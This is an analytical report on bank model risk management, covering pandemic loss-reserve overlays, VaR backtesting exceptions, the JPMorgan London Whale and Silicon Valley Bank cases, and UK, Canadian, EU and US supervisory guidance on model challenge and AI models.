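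So people did notice that the models had failed, mostly through their own judgment. But the pandemic was an unusually easy change to notice. Every manager knew about the lockdowns, and in March 2020 the PRA told banks that they might need overlays to allow for government support (*PRA letter on impairment of loans to borrowers affected by Covid-19*). Banks received no such letter when subprime lenders quietly stopped checking their borrowers.

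### Trading losses in March 2020

Trading models failed faster and more visibly. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses data that Federal Reserve staff collected from nine of the largest US banks, which together had 57 VaR exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, compared with about 0.6 a quarter expected from a sound model. The banks lost $6.3 billion on the days of those exceptions, with the largest share from credit markets.

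Under US rules, exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement automatically. The bank multiplies its VaR estimates by 3 if it has had up to four exceptions in 250 days, by 3.5 if it has had six, and by 4 if it has had ten or more. Six exceptions therefore raise this part of the requirement by about 17%. For US banks as a whole, the March exceptions would have added $3.3 billion, or 9% of their capital requirement for market risk.

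US regulators prevented the increase. They first froze each bank's multiplier at its end-2019 level, and later excluded every exception between March 6 and March 27, 2020. Regulators elsewhere took similar steps. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks temporarily offset the effect of new exceptions, and the ECB lowered another multiplier that it sets itself, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Announces Capital Requirements Relief for Market Risk* (2020).

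The regulators argued that markets had behaved abnormally and the models were not at fault. Abboud and colleagues tested this by applying standard models to a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which updated its estimates daily and responded quickly to volatility, had six exceptions in the quarter, about as many as the banks had. A version with week-old market data and settings from 2019 had 11.

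This is reasonable evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives, but it has some weaknesses, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Banks tend to set VaR cautiously because underestimating it costs them more than overestimating it, so some of their models may have had fewer exceptions only because their estimates were already high. The banks' portfolios were also far more complicated than the test portfolio, and the researchers worked for one of the regulators whose decision they were assessing.

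The comparison does not show that the models were accurate, because all of them, including the best benchmark, had roughly ten times as many exceptions as they should have. Excluding the exceptions was fair if the multiplier exists to punish careless modeling, but if it exists to make banks hold more capital when their risk estimates are too low, the exceptions should count whatever caused them.

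The regulators had a better reason. Raising capital requirements during a crash could make banks cut back on trading and lending, which would deepen the downturn. The banks were also not in immediate trouble. The US back-test assumes that a bank keeps its previous day's positions, and gains on new trades during the day more than made up for the losses on those positions. A supervisor could accept both points and still treat the exceptions as a sign that the models needed work.

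Stress scenarios had not covered these conditions. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a "severely adverse" scenario in which the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by 0.6 percentage points. The yield actually fell by 1.34 points from peak to trough in the first quarter. The extra yield on top-rated five-year municipal bonds rose by 2.15 points, compared with 0.28 points in the scenario.

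### How large the adjustments to reserves were

At a group of large US banks, total reserves rose 65% in the first quarter of 2020, according to Wall (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. About half of the increase came from the change in accounting standard and half from higher expected losses. Wall's figures combine model output with judgment, so they do not show how much managers adjusted that output.

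The UK and euro-area figures do isolate the adjustments, although they measure them in different ways.

| Banks and date | Measure | Average | Range across banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2020 | Change to the models' reserves | −9% | Below −30% to +73% |
| UK, June 2021 | Change to the models' reserves | +21% | +7% to +78% |
| UK, June 2021 | Share of total reserves | 22% | 6% to 76% |
| UK, June 2022 | Share of total reserves | 17% | 6% to 45% |
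| Euro area, end of 2023 | Share of reserves on performing loans | About 25% | Varied considerably |

The two UK figures for June 2021 come from different letters and do not quite match. If adjustments added 21% to the models' reserves, they would make up about 17% of the total, not 22%, so the PRA must have changed its method or the group of banks it covered.

Adjustments also varied widely around the average. In June 2020 the typical UK adjustment reduced reserves, because managers thought the models did not account for government support. Yet one bank raised its models' figure by 73%, while another cut its figure by more than 30%. Differences in the banks' loans and models explain some of the gap. Saporta also noted that early in the pandemic there was no real consensus even on the most likely course of the economy.

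### Whether the judgment was right

Losses turned out much lower than the reserves implied. UK banks had set aside £20 billion for credit losses by late 2020, according to Retail Banker International's *UK banks able to ride out the pandemic BoE says*. By June 2022, most had released the bulk of their adjustments for Covid-19. *CECL adoption*, by the accounting firm Crowe, shows that US banks wrote off a far smaller share of their loans than their reserves would suggest. US banks released reserves during much of 2022, then slowly began adding to them again late in the year.

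On this evidence, UK managers were right in mid-2020 to think their models overstated losses, but they did not cut reserves nearly enough. Their additions in 2021 look mostly unnecessary in hindsight. The models' low figures may have been closer to the actual losses, but only because support had distorted the data behind them.

Hindsight is a harsh standard, however. A reserve is meant to cover the average loss over several possible futures. Suppose that in 2020 the imaginary bank saw a 30% chance that support would fail and 420 borrowers would default, and a 70% chance that it would work and only 90 would. The right reserve was

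0.3 × $4.2 million + 0.7 × $0.9 million = $1.89 million

If support then worked, the bank would release more than half of this, even though its judgment had been sound. One good outcome would not show whether 30% was a sensible estimate. In practice, the probability that UK banks assigned to their most severe scenario in June 2021 ranged from 2% to 30%.

It is easier to test whether adjustments improved on the models. The 2011 guidance recommended that a bank revising a model compare both the original and the adjusted forecasts with actual outcomes, and a bank can do the same for an overlay. Say the imaginary bank had 90 defaults. The model predicted 420 and the staff adjusted that to 270, which cut the error from 330 to 180. They were right that the model had failed, but their figure was still three times the actual number. Had they cut the model's figure by only the UK average of 9%, they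 would have predicted 382 defaults and removed little of the error.

Comparing sectors would be a better test. If a bank added most to its reserves for restaurants and its judgment was sound, restaurants' losses should have exceeded the model's prediction by more than other sectors' losses did. This would separate managers' knowledge of their borrowers from luck about the economy as a whole. In a 2021 letter, Saporta urged banks to back-test reserves with and without adjustments, and a 2022 letter said they could still do so more often and in more detail. Neither letter gives results from such tests, so although there is good evidence that managers recognized the models' failure, there is little evidence of how well they corrected it.

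### Adjustments and profits

Managers may choose a figure for reasons other than accuracy. A bank can add to its reserves in a good year, when shareholders will hardly notice, and release the money in a bad one. The ECB looked for signs of this in 51 banks' accounts for the end of 2023. Banks with higher profits before loan losses had larger overlays relative to their lending, and the relationship was statistically significant. Reserves that came directly from the models showed no such relationship.

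The ECB concluded that banks had used overlays to manage their earnings. The contrast with the models' reserves supports this, because both figures cover the same banks and loans. But the analysis covers a single date, and profitable banks may lend more to businesses whose risks the models miss. Tracking each bank over several years would give stronger evidence, because a bank that smooths its earnings should release overlays when its profits fall, whether or not its loans have become safer. The data also postdate the pandemic, so they do not show why banks made their adjustments in 2020 and 2021.

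*Manager characteristics and the informativeness of banks' loan loss provisioning* links individual managers' discretion to slower provisioning and to reserves that match later write-offs less closely. The paper covers discretion over reserves in general, not pandemic overlays, but it gives a reason not to assume that a manager's figure is better than a model's just because the model is known to be poor.

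### Overlays after the pandemic

Banks kept adjusting model output after the pandemic, this time for inflation, energy supply, war, climate change and higher interest rates. The ECB calls these "novel risks" because there is too little historical data to model them. At the end of 2023, overlays were as prominent at euro-area banks as they had been during the pandemic.

The ECB found this plausible. It considered an overlay better than forcing a new risk into a statistical model without enough data, and ignoring the risk the worst option. The share of banks reserving for climate and environmental risks had risen from 16% to 55% in a year. But a third of banks still lacked a sound process and relied too heavily on purely subjective judgment. Depending on the risk, 12% to 21% of banks counted only its effect on the economy as a whole. That approach would miss losses from a trade war that bankrupted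 exporters but left national output unchanged.

The ECB's most serious criticism was that many banks contradicted themselves by adding an overlay for a new risk while still classifying the affected loans as healthy. Under IFRS 9, a bank reserves for the next twelve months' expected losses on a healthy loan, and for expected losses over the loan's remaining life once its risk has risen significantly. Suppose the risk has risen significantly on a bank's 1,000 loans to hotel workers. It expects 4% to default within a year and 10% by the time they are due to be repaid, with a loss of $10,000 on each default. The reserve should be $1 million, but a bank that still classifies the loans as healthy reserves $400,000. Only 49% of banks linked their overlays even partly to this classification.

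Banks with weaker practices also had lower reserves relative to their loans. The ECB took this as a sign that these banks were not covering their risks. The ECB may be right, but it did not compare the reserves with later losses, and the pandemic had just shown that larger reserves are not necessarily more accurate.

The PRA has been less patient with overlays than the ECB. Saporta called them "only a temporary solution" and pressed banks to rebuild their models so that they would need fewer. The ECB's patience makes sense where banks had no data to fit a model to, as no earlier pandemic had come with wage subsidies. But many UK models also failed to distinguish between sectors, and some banks had a single segment for each type of loan. The PRA's pressure suits these faults, which banks could fix where they had the data and which repeated overlays would only hide.

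The consultancy d-fine, in *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), writes that the ECB's report has forced banks to include novel risks in their reserves. Its suggestions include adding economic scenarios and changing the default probabilities for certain industries. UK banks have made slow progress on their models. In September 2025 the PRA again described model risk as elevated because the causes of credit losses differed from those the models were built to capture (A&O Shearman, *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses*, 2025). Banks were still working through multi-year plans to improve or replace models with longstanding faults (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL*, 2025).

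Developers rebuilding the models must decide how to treat data from the pandemic. If they include 2020 and 2021 without correction, the new model will associate mass unemployment with few defaults, and it will predict too few defaults in the next recession if governments do not step in again. If they leave those years out, they lose recent evidence. Some UK banks put off updating their models to avoid the problem, and by 2021 they had a backlog of models built on data several years old.

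## Warnings that did not change the decision at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

A warning about a model helps a bank only if someone acts on it. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that made a dangerous trading position look about half as risky. The bank later lost about $6 billion on that position. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption that had kept its measured interest-rate risk above its own limit. It failed in March 2023. In both cases people inside the bank had seen signs of trouble months earlier.

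### How a finding becomes a decision

Suppose the imaginary bank's reviewers have reported the scorecard's error on short credit histories. The error costs the bank an average of $130 on each of 600 loans a year, or $6,500 a month. The developers promise to fix it within three months.

If the bank only sets a deadline, it keeps losing $6,500 a month until the developers finish the repair. Also capping these loans at ten a month until then cuts the monthly loss to $1,300 and gives the lending division, which wants to lend more, a reason to press the developers to hurry.

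The bank must also decide what happens if the developers miss the deadline. If the scorecard's approval lapses, the lending division must request and justify an extension. If approval continues, the reviewers must argue for withdrawing a model that the business now relies on. Most people find it easier to leave things as they are, so this choice may matter more than the length of the deadline.

The lending division may sometimes have a good reason to exceed the cap, such as a new branch near a university. Each exception needs a stated reason, an end date and a named owner who answers for any losses. The owner's manager should not approve it if both earn bonuses on the loans. Reviewers who disagree should be able to appeal to the chief risk officer and then to the board's risk committee.

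Someone must also have the authority to withdraw the scorecard altogether. That person needs a fallback, such as the previous scorecard or a team of loan officers. Otherwise, withdrawing it would halt all personal lending, and hardly anyone would do that.

The 2011 guidance, as the FDIC adopted it, let reviewers escalate such findings to people with the standing to get faults fixed promptly. In the 2026 text, the FDIC and the other agencies suggest that documentation can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, but they do not discuss who may stop a model from being used.

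The 2011 guidance accepted a record of changed models as evidence of reviewers' influence, but reviewers can fill such a record with small corrections that nobody minds. Changes that the business opposed and that cost it money are much better evidence. The direction of a change also matters, because JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank each changed a model that was showing too much risk in a way that made the risk look smaller.

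### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London team also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. By early 2012 the team's positions were so large that traders at other firms nicknamed one of its members the London Whale.

In January the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. In its March 2013 report on the losses, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. The request he received included a statement that an improved model for the portfolio was coming.

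The model's developer worked for the London team and reported to one of its traders, who told him by email on January 23 to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the email from the January 2013 report by the bank's own task force. The task force found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers hurry.

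The bank approved the model at the end of January. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office's VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, which took it from 39% above the original limit to 31% below it. The traders had not reduced their positions, and the portfolio's face value roughly tripled over the first three months of the year.

#### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers noticed that staff calculated VaR by hand, copying data from one spreadsheet to another. They called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to the task force's findings as reproduced by the consultancy Calleam. They approved the model anyway, with a plan requiring the office to upgrade its systems. The task force found that nobody checked whether it had.

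The reviewers also never compared the new model's results with the old model's, though they were supposed to find out whether the new model was more accurate. They reasoned that it would be, because it was more sophisticated, and that a comparison was therefore unnecessary.

A comparison would have shown them a drop of about half, and they could have asked for the reason. Part of the reason was a mistake in a spreadsheet. To estimate how much a rate moved, the developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates:

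relative change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

According to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The error halves every movement and therefore the estimated volatility. Because VaR is roughly proportional to volatility, an error that affected every instrument would cut VaR by about half.

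The task force could not determine how much of the actual drop in VaR came from the error. It was unclear whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in the estimated correlations would have offset some of its effect. The new method may therefore have lowered VaR even without the error.

A back-test could also have exposed the problem. If a desk's daily results follow a bell curve and its 99% VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed VaR on about 12% of days instead of 1%, or about 31 days a year instead of 2.5. The desk would expect five such days within about two months. With enough past data, the reviewers could have run this test before approving the model, but they accepted the limited back-testing that the office supplied.

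#### Warnings from other measures

VaR was only one of the office's risk measures. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. In February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion. The $6.3 billion figure was an estimate of an extreme loss, not a forecast, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, a figure that large warranted an investigation, whether the cause was the model or the portfolio.

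| When (2012) | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Chief executive and senior risk managers | VaR was over the limit and a new model was coming | Raised the limit temporarily |
| January | Model reviewers | The spreadsheets were prone to error | Approved the model with a plan for repairs |
| February | Risk manager in the investment office | Another model showed a possible $6.3 billion loss | Dismissed the figure |
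| January to April | Managers and risk staff in the investment office | The portfolio was repeatedly breaching its limits | Let the portfolio grow until late March |
| January to April | OCC examiners | The bank's reports showed the breaches and the fall in VaR | Did not investigate them |
| May | Senior management | Losses were growing and the new model had faults | Went back to the old model |

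#### What was missing

The clearest problem was incentives, since the developer worked for the people whose limit his model would ease, and his manager was urging him to get it approved quickly. *Case 088* points out that the bank asked whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who was proposing it. This is a secondary source, but the task force's account of the email supports its argument.

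The people involved varied in competence. The task force found that the developer had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more help than he got. The office's new chief risk officer "was learning the role" while the traders were building the position, according to the task force's report as quoted in CFO magazine. The reviewers recognized that the process was fragile, but they left out a basic comparison.

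The reviewers had influence because the office needed their approval, but they approved the model despite having documented its faults. Some of the office's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge it, as CFO also reports. The reviewers' repair plan was also weak, because the model stayed in use whether or not anyone carried out the plan.

The bank's account deserves some caution because bank executives ran the task force, and they had reason to emphasize one developer's spreadsheet. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, criticized the task force's report for treating Dimon gently. But the report's findings on the model review are more credible because they embarrass the bank, and the Senate subcommittee, which had its own access to documents and witnesses, reached similar conclusions about the model.

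The JPMorgan case mainly concerns how a bank challenges a new model. The market did move against the traders, but the model's main faults were present when the bank approved it, so reviewers did not need to detect a change in market conditions to find them.

The board's remedies were mostly about influence. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), its risk committee would receive more systematic reports on model approvals, significant model risk and responses to breached limits. The committee would also have to agree to the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, and the bank would consult it on that officer's pay. These changes make it harder for a business line to remove a critic. With them in place, the board still would not have learned that two models' results differed by half, because nobody had compared them.

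The board also cut Dimon's total pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before. The same filing reports record net earnings of $21.3 billion. Even a loss this large did not threaten the bank, and an examiner might have struggled to show the material financial harm that the OCC's rule has required since November 2026.

### Silicon Valley Bank's measure of interest-rate risk

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes the failure partly to the bank's concentrated customer base and its reliance on uninsured deposits. Managers also pursued growth without the controls it required. While interest rates were low, they put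 much of the new money into long-term securities.

Such securities lose value when rates rise, because investors can buy new ones that pay more. The bank tracked this risk using the economic value of its equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. A model estimated how far that value would fall if rates rose by a given amount, and the bank set a limit on the estimated fall.

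#### How one assumption changes the result

A simplified example is a bank with $100 billion in securities, $92 billion in deposits and $8 billion in equity. Its securities have a duration of five years, so each percentage-point rise in rates lowers their value by about 5%. A two-point rise costs the bank about $10 billion.

Deposits offset part of this loss. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay little interest, the bank benefits from cheap funding while rates elsewhere are high. In the model, this appears as a fall in the value of what the bank owes. The longer customers are assumed to stay, the larger the benefit:

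fall in equity value = 2% × (5 × $100 billion − D × $92 billion)

where D is the duration of the deposits in years.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss of equity value | Share of $8 billion equity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.6 billion | 33% |
| 2 years | $6.3 billion | 79% |
| 0 years (customers leave at once) | $10.0 billion | 125% |

If the limit is 50%, a bank with the same securities and customers breaches it when it assumes a duration of two years and complies when it assumes four. The bank cannot observe the right duration directly, so it has to estimate it from customers' past behavior, and that record may be short or come from a period of low rates.

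#### What the bank did in 2022

*Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, reports that the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, a month after the Federal Reserve started raising rates, the bank's managers began assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk.

According to the review, the new assumption was poorly supported. Deposits had grown so fast that the bank had little history for many of them, and rising rates usually give customers a reason to move their money sooner. The bank also served start-ups, which spend their deposits when investors stop funding them. Any of these facts would have justified assuming that deposits would leave sooner, or at least testing that assumption.

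Banks can have good reasons to revise such assumptions, and Silicon Valley Bank could cite a study of its deposits. But when it failed its own liquidity stress tests in 2022, it again switched to less conservative assumptions. It also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose. Its managers were focused on short-term income, which selling securities or keeping the hedges would have reduced.

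By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had unrealized losses of about $15 billion on securities it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of $16 billion. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Unlike JPMorgan's VaR model, Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk measure gave warning of a real change in conditions. When rates rose, the bank suffered the kind of loss the measure had indicated for years. The measure did not predict a run, and a bank with more insured deposits might have survived the same losses. But if managers had acted on the breaches in 2021, they would have had much smaller losses to announce in 2023.

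#### The supervisors' delay

Federal Reserve supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 despite repeatedly observing weak risk management, and they rated its liquidity strong over the same period. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted shortcomings in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022.

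| When | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Bank managers | The measure repeatedly breached its limit | Kept buying long-term securities |
| 2017 to 2021 | Federal Reserve supervisors | Risk management was weak | Rated management satisfactory |
| April 2022 | Bank managers | Rates were rising and the measure was over its limit | Changed the deposit assumption |
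| November 2022 | Federal Reserve supervisors | The bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable | Issued a finding and planned to lower a rating |
| March 2023 | Depositors | The bank had sold securities at a loss | Withdrew their money |

Silicon Valley Bank failed before supervisors had finalized the lower rating. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. A long list of findings can make supervision look close even when the most dangerous problem has not yet been addressed.

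The review also described a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on managers even when they saw growing problems (PBS, *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*). The inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked closely at what rising rates would do to the bank's securities (Banking Exchange, *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk*).

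People disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, partly blamed looser rules for mid-sized banks and pressure to supervise less assertively. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners already had considerable powers but had focused on the wrong things. It called for them to concentrate on core financial risks and compared much of their existing work to management consulting.

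Both explanations fit the known facts. The supervisors could have issued a finding on interest-rate risk in 2020 under the rules they had, which supports the testimony. But they needed confidence that their superiors would back them, which supports Barr's explanation.

Under the 2026 changes, examiners are to put material financial risks first, as the testimony advised. The changes could also make it harder to act early. In 2021, when the bank could have reduced its risk most cheaply, few forecasters expected rates to rise so far, and an examiner would have struggled to show that the bank's position was *likely* to cause material harm.

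#### What was missing

Incentives were poor at Silicon Valley Bank too. The review found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, but not on any measure of risk. A manager who sold long-term securities in 2021 would have reduced the earnings on which that pay depended.

Competence is harder to judge. The original measure showed the danger, so someone at the bank had the skill to build and run it. But the bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and the review criticized the board for lacking the information and expertise to challenge management.

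The most serious weakness was a lack of influence. The bank had a limit, a measure and staff who reported breaches, but a breach did not force anyone to reduce the risk. Managers could comply by changing an assumption, and nobody with enough authority refused to let them.

### When a warning did lead to action

Few cases of reviewers stopping a bad model become public. A model stopped before use causes no loss, so neither a Senate committee nor a newspaper investigates. Banks also keep most validation reports private, and supervisors treat their findings as confidential. The known cases are therefore mostly failures and cannot show how often challenge works.

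As losses grew in the spring of 2012, JPMorgan staff re-examined the new VaR model and found more problems. In May the bank returned to the old model, which it could do quickly because it had kept it. It then restated the investment office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, compared with the $67 million it had reported in April. The correction was embarrassing to publish, and it came after the traders had built the position.

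Goldman Sachs is a better example of acting early, although it changed its positions rather than a model. In December 2006 its mortgage desk lost small sums on ten trading days in a row. The chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders, risk managers and finance staff. They went through the desk's positions, decided that the firm had too much exposure to mortgages, and began to reduce it.

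Viniar later told the New York Times that Goldman had many important models but none mattered more than its daily profit and loss. Goldman valued its positions every day at the prices it thought it could get for them, so losses showed up quickly. A bank that values loans at the amount it lent has no such daily signal.

If a desk is equally likely to gain or lose money on any day, and the results are independent, a firm with 20 desks should see about two runs of ten losing days a year by chance. Such a run is therefore limited evidence of a problem. It was still a good reason to hold a meeting, which would take only a few hours, though not to sell everything.

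All three conditions for challenge were present. The finance staff's pay did not depend on the mortgage desk, the people in the room understood the positions, and the chief financial officer could make the traders sell. At JPMorgan, risk staff in the investment office had more evidence, including hundreds of breached limits, but did not get the traders to reduce their positions in time.

Goldman's story is also imperfect evidence. It became famous because the decision turned out well and one of the people who made it told the story. Other firms may have held similar meetings about desks that then recovered, or may have cut their exposure too early and lost money. Goldman's risk control also protected the firm but not its customers. Goldman went on to bet against the mortgage market while selling mortgage investments to clients, and in 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a regulator's charge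 that it had misled investors in one of them.

### Whether the guidance was to blame

People often argue that managers failed in cases like these and that the guidance was sound. JPMorgan supports this view better than Silicon Valley Bank does. The 2011 guidance had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan approved its new VaR model. The guidance's warning about spreadsheets, call for comparisons with other models and limits on using deficient models all applied. Reviewers who followed it would probably have found that the new model's VaR was half the old model's.

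The guidance also covered what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, since it called for validation of material changes to a model, and a changed assumption that brings a bank back within its limit is surely material. In 2006, Goldman was an investment bank outside the OCC's supervision, and the guidance did not appear until 2011, but Goldman's managers acted anyway. These three cases suggest that the guidance is neither necessary for good management nor enough to prevent bad management.

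Supervisors wanted independent challenge because some bank managers would rather not hear bad news. The requirement is most useful at those banks, but it works there only if someone outside the business line can enforce it. At both JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had relevant information and did not use it in time. The guidance described the right checks, but neither the banks nor their supervisors made sure that a failed check had consequences.

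The guidance could also have been more specific about changes to a measure that is over its limit. Whenever a unit in breach proposes a new model or assumption, a bank could require reports to show the old and new figures side by side for several months. The old figure would continue to count against the limit until someone outside the unit explained the difference. JPMorgan's reports would have shown the old figure of $132 million next to the new figure of $66 million.

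Some old models are too cautious, so such a rule would sometimes force a desk with a sound new model to cut good positions or ask for a temporary exception while it waited. But an exception has an owner and an end date, and it keeps the higher figure visible. When a bank changes the model instead, the breach disappears from its reports, and managers who see only the new figure have no reason to ask about it.

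## Rules on challenge and monitoring outside the United States

The UK's PRA already asks banks for something close to this side-by-side comparison. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), a bank that makes a material change to a model should compare the model's outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes.

SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, issued its final *Guideline E-23* (2025) in September 2025, effective May 1, 2027. Both are guidance, whereas the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation is law. Its rules on internal ratings bind any bank that wants to use its own credit models to calculate how much capital it needs.

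| | UK (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) | EU capital rules | US (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | Validators with separate reporting lines | Reviewers independent of development | Independent risk control unit | Objective experts; structure left to the bank |
| Overrides and adjustments | Analyze results; review adjustments independently | Procedures for overlays; excessive overrides can justify retiring a model | Record each rating override and analyze results by person | Overlays mentioned once, overrides not at all |
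| How often to review | Depends on the model's risk tier | Depends on risk rating, plus trigger events | At least yearly | Up to the bank |
| Who is accountable | A named senior manager | Senior management | The board or its committee | Up to the bank |
| AI | Covered | Covered | Covered if it sets capital | Covered, except generative and agentic AI |
| Cost of a breach | No set penalty, but possible action against bank or manager | No penalty named | More capital, limits on use or loss of permission | None, unless the bank breaks a law or is unsafe or unsound |

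### A named manager in the UK

The PRA expects each bank to make one senior manager responsible for its whole system of model risk management and to record this in the manager's official statement of responsibilities. The manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models. The job may include ensuring effective challenge, providing enough staff and acting promptly when model risk exceeds what the board has accepted.

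The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a supervisory expectation with "enforcement bite". SS1/23 does not itself create an offense, but the PRA's rules require every bank to have effective risk management systems, and a bank that ignored SS1/23 would struggle to show that it had them. If a bank breaks a rule, the PRA can also act against the responsible manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

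Personal accountability would at least have settled who had to answer for the new deposit assumption at Silicon Valley Bank, but that person might still not have understood it. A manager responsible for 2,500 models cannot read every review, so this accountability works only if reviewers can report problems to senior management.

The PRA expects validators to have reporting lines separate from those of developers and model owners, and access to the board or its committees. SS1/23 also keeps the passage on incentives that the US agencies dropped, since validators should have the standing and the incentives to report a model's limitations.

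Some of the PRA's other expectations would have helped in the pandemic. A bank's inventory should record each model's "operating boundaries", meaning the range of data its developers used, and the bank should assume that risk increases when the model is used outside them. Reports should show a model's results with and without any adjustment, and prolonged use of an adjustment should trigger a new validation.

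In SS1/23, the PRA puts individual overrides in the same category as overlays and asks banks to analyze how they perform, but it does not ask for the breakdown by reason that the OCC wanted in 1997.

SS1/23 also leaves out many banks because the PRA, after consulting the industry, limited it to firms with permission to use internal models for capital (*PS6/23*, 2023). A bank that relies on scorecards for all its lending but calculates capital by the standard method is outside its scope, although the PRA invites such banks to use the principles.

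### What the PRA found when it looked

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has finished its first review of how one group of banks applies SS1/23 and plans to finish the rest by the end of 2026, according to its annual report for 2025/26. It has told banks to prioritise fixing the shortcomings. Jackson and Scott (2026) said in *International Banks Supervision*, a letter to the heads of foreign banks in the UK, that the PRA would keep checking progress with the accountable senior managers.

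The most detailed public findings concern AI and machine learning. The PRA discussed them with 21 firms in October 2025 (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe banks whose practice did not match their policies. In the PRA's example, a policy rates every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but the inventory lists AI models as low. Because the rating determines how closely reviewers examine a model, a model with a wrong entry can receive much less scrutiny than the policy requires.

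Banks' policies tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly set no numerical limits. The PRA thought that checks every six months might be too rare for models that recalibrate themselves. Suppose the imaginary bank lets its scorecard refit itself every month and tests only changes of 5% or more. Six successive cuts of 3% would lower the predicted default rate from 2% to

2% × 0.97⁶ = 1.67%

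On 10,000 loans, the scorecard would predict 167 defaults instead of 200, and no single change would have triggered a test. The PRA recommends tracking the cumulative effect of small changes. It also suggests that banks approve a fallback model in advance and, for extreme cases, have a way to switch off the AI model.

Banks often use software that ranks inputs by how much each is estimated to have contributed to an AI model's prediction. Two PRA researchers, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, compared such rankings with the true importance of each input and found that correlated inputs distorted them. In some rankings, an input whose true rank was 46th appeared in the top ten. A reviewer who trusted such a ranking could spend days questioning an input that hardly mattered.

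The slides show that banks can adopt a policy that meets the PRA's expectations and then not follow it. They do not show how common each weakness is, because they do not give the number of banks that had it.

### Canada's broad definition and Singapore's AI rules

Canada's guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks, but OSFI expects less work where the risk is lower. Its definition of a model includes methods built on judgment. The table of points that a loan officer drew up from experience would count as a model in Canada, but probably not under the US definition. Industry respondents wanted a narrower definition. OSFI replied, in a letter published with the guideline, that it had deliberately kept the definition broad and that institutions could match their effort to each model's risk.

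OSFI expects scheduled reviews at intervals that depend on the model's risk rating, rather than at a fixed interval. It also lists events that should prompt a review, such as a breach of performance limits or a significant change in the data. These events can lead to a review sooner than an annual schedule would, but only if someone notices them. After the local employers closed, for example, nothing on the list would have prompted a review of the scorecard for months.

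OSFI is unusually clear about retiring models. It lists severe failure, repeated breaches and "excessive overrides" as possible reasons. It also wants banks to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, as JPMorgan did with its old VaR model.

The guideline is weaker on approval. A model with known weaknesses may be approved if the bank has controls that compensate for them, or if the model's "stakeholder group" justifies its use. That group includes developers, users and reviewers, so people who want the model can help argue for it. OSFI also does not ask for a single accountable manager, and it would have to use its general powers to impose any sanction.

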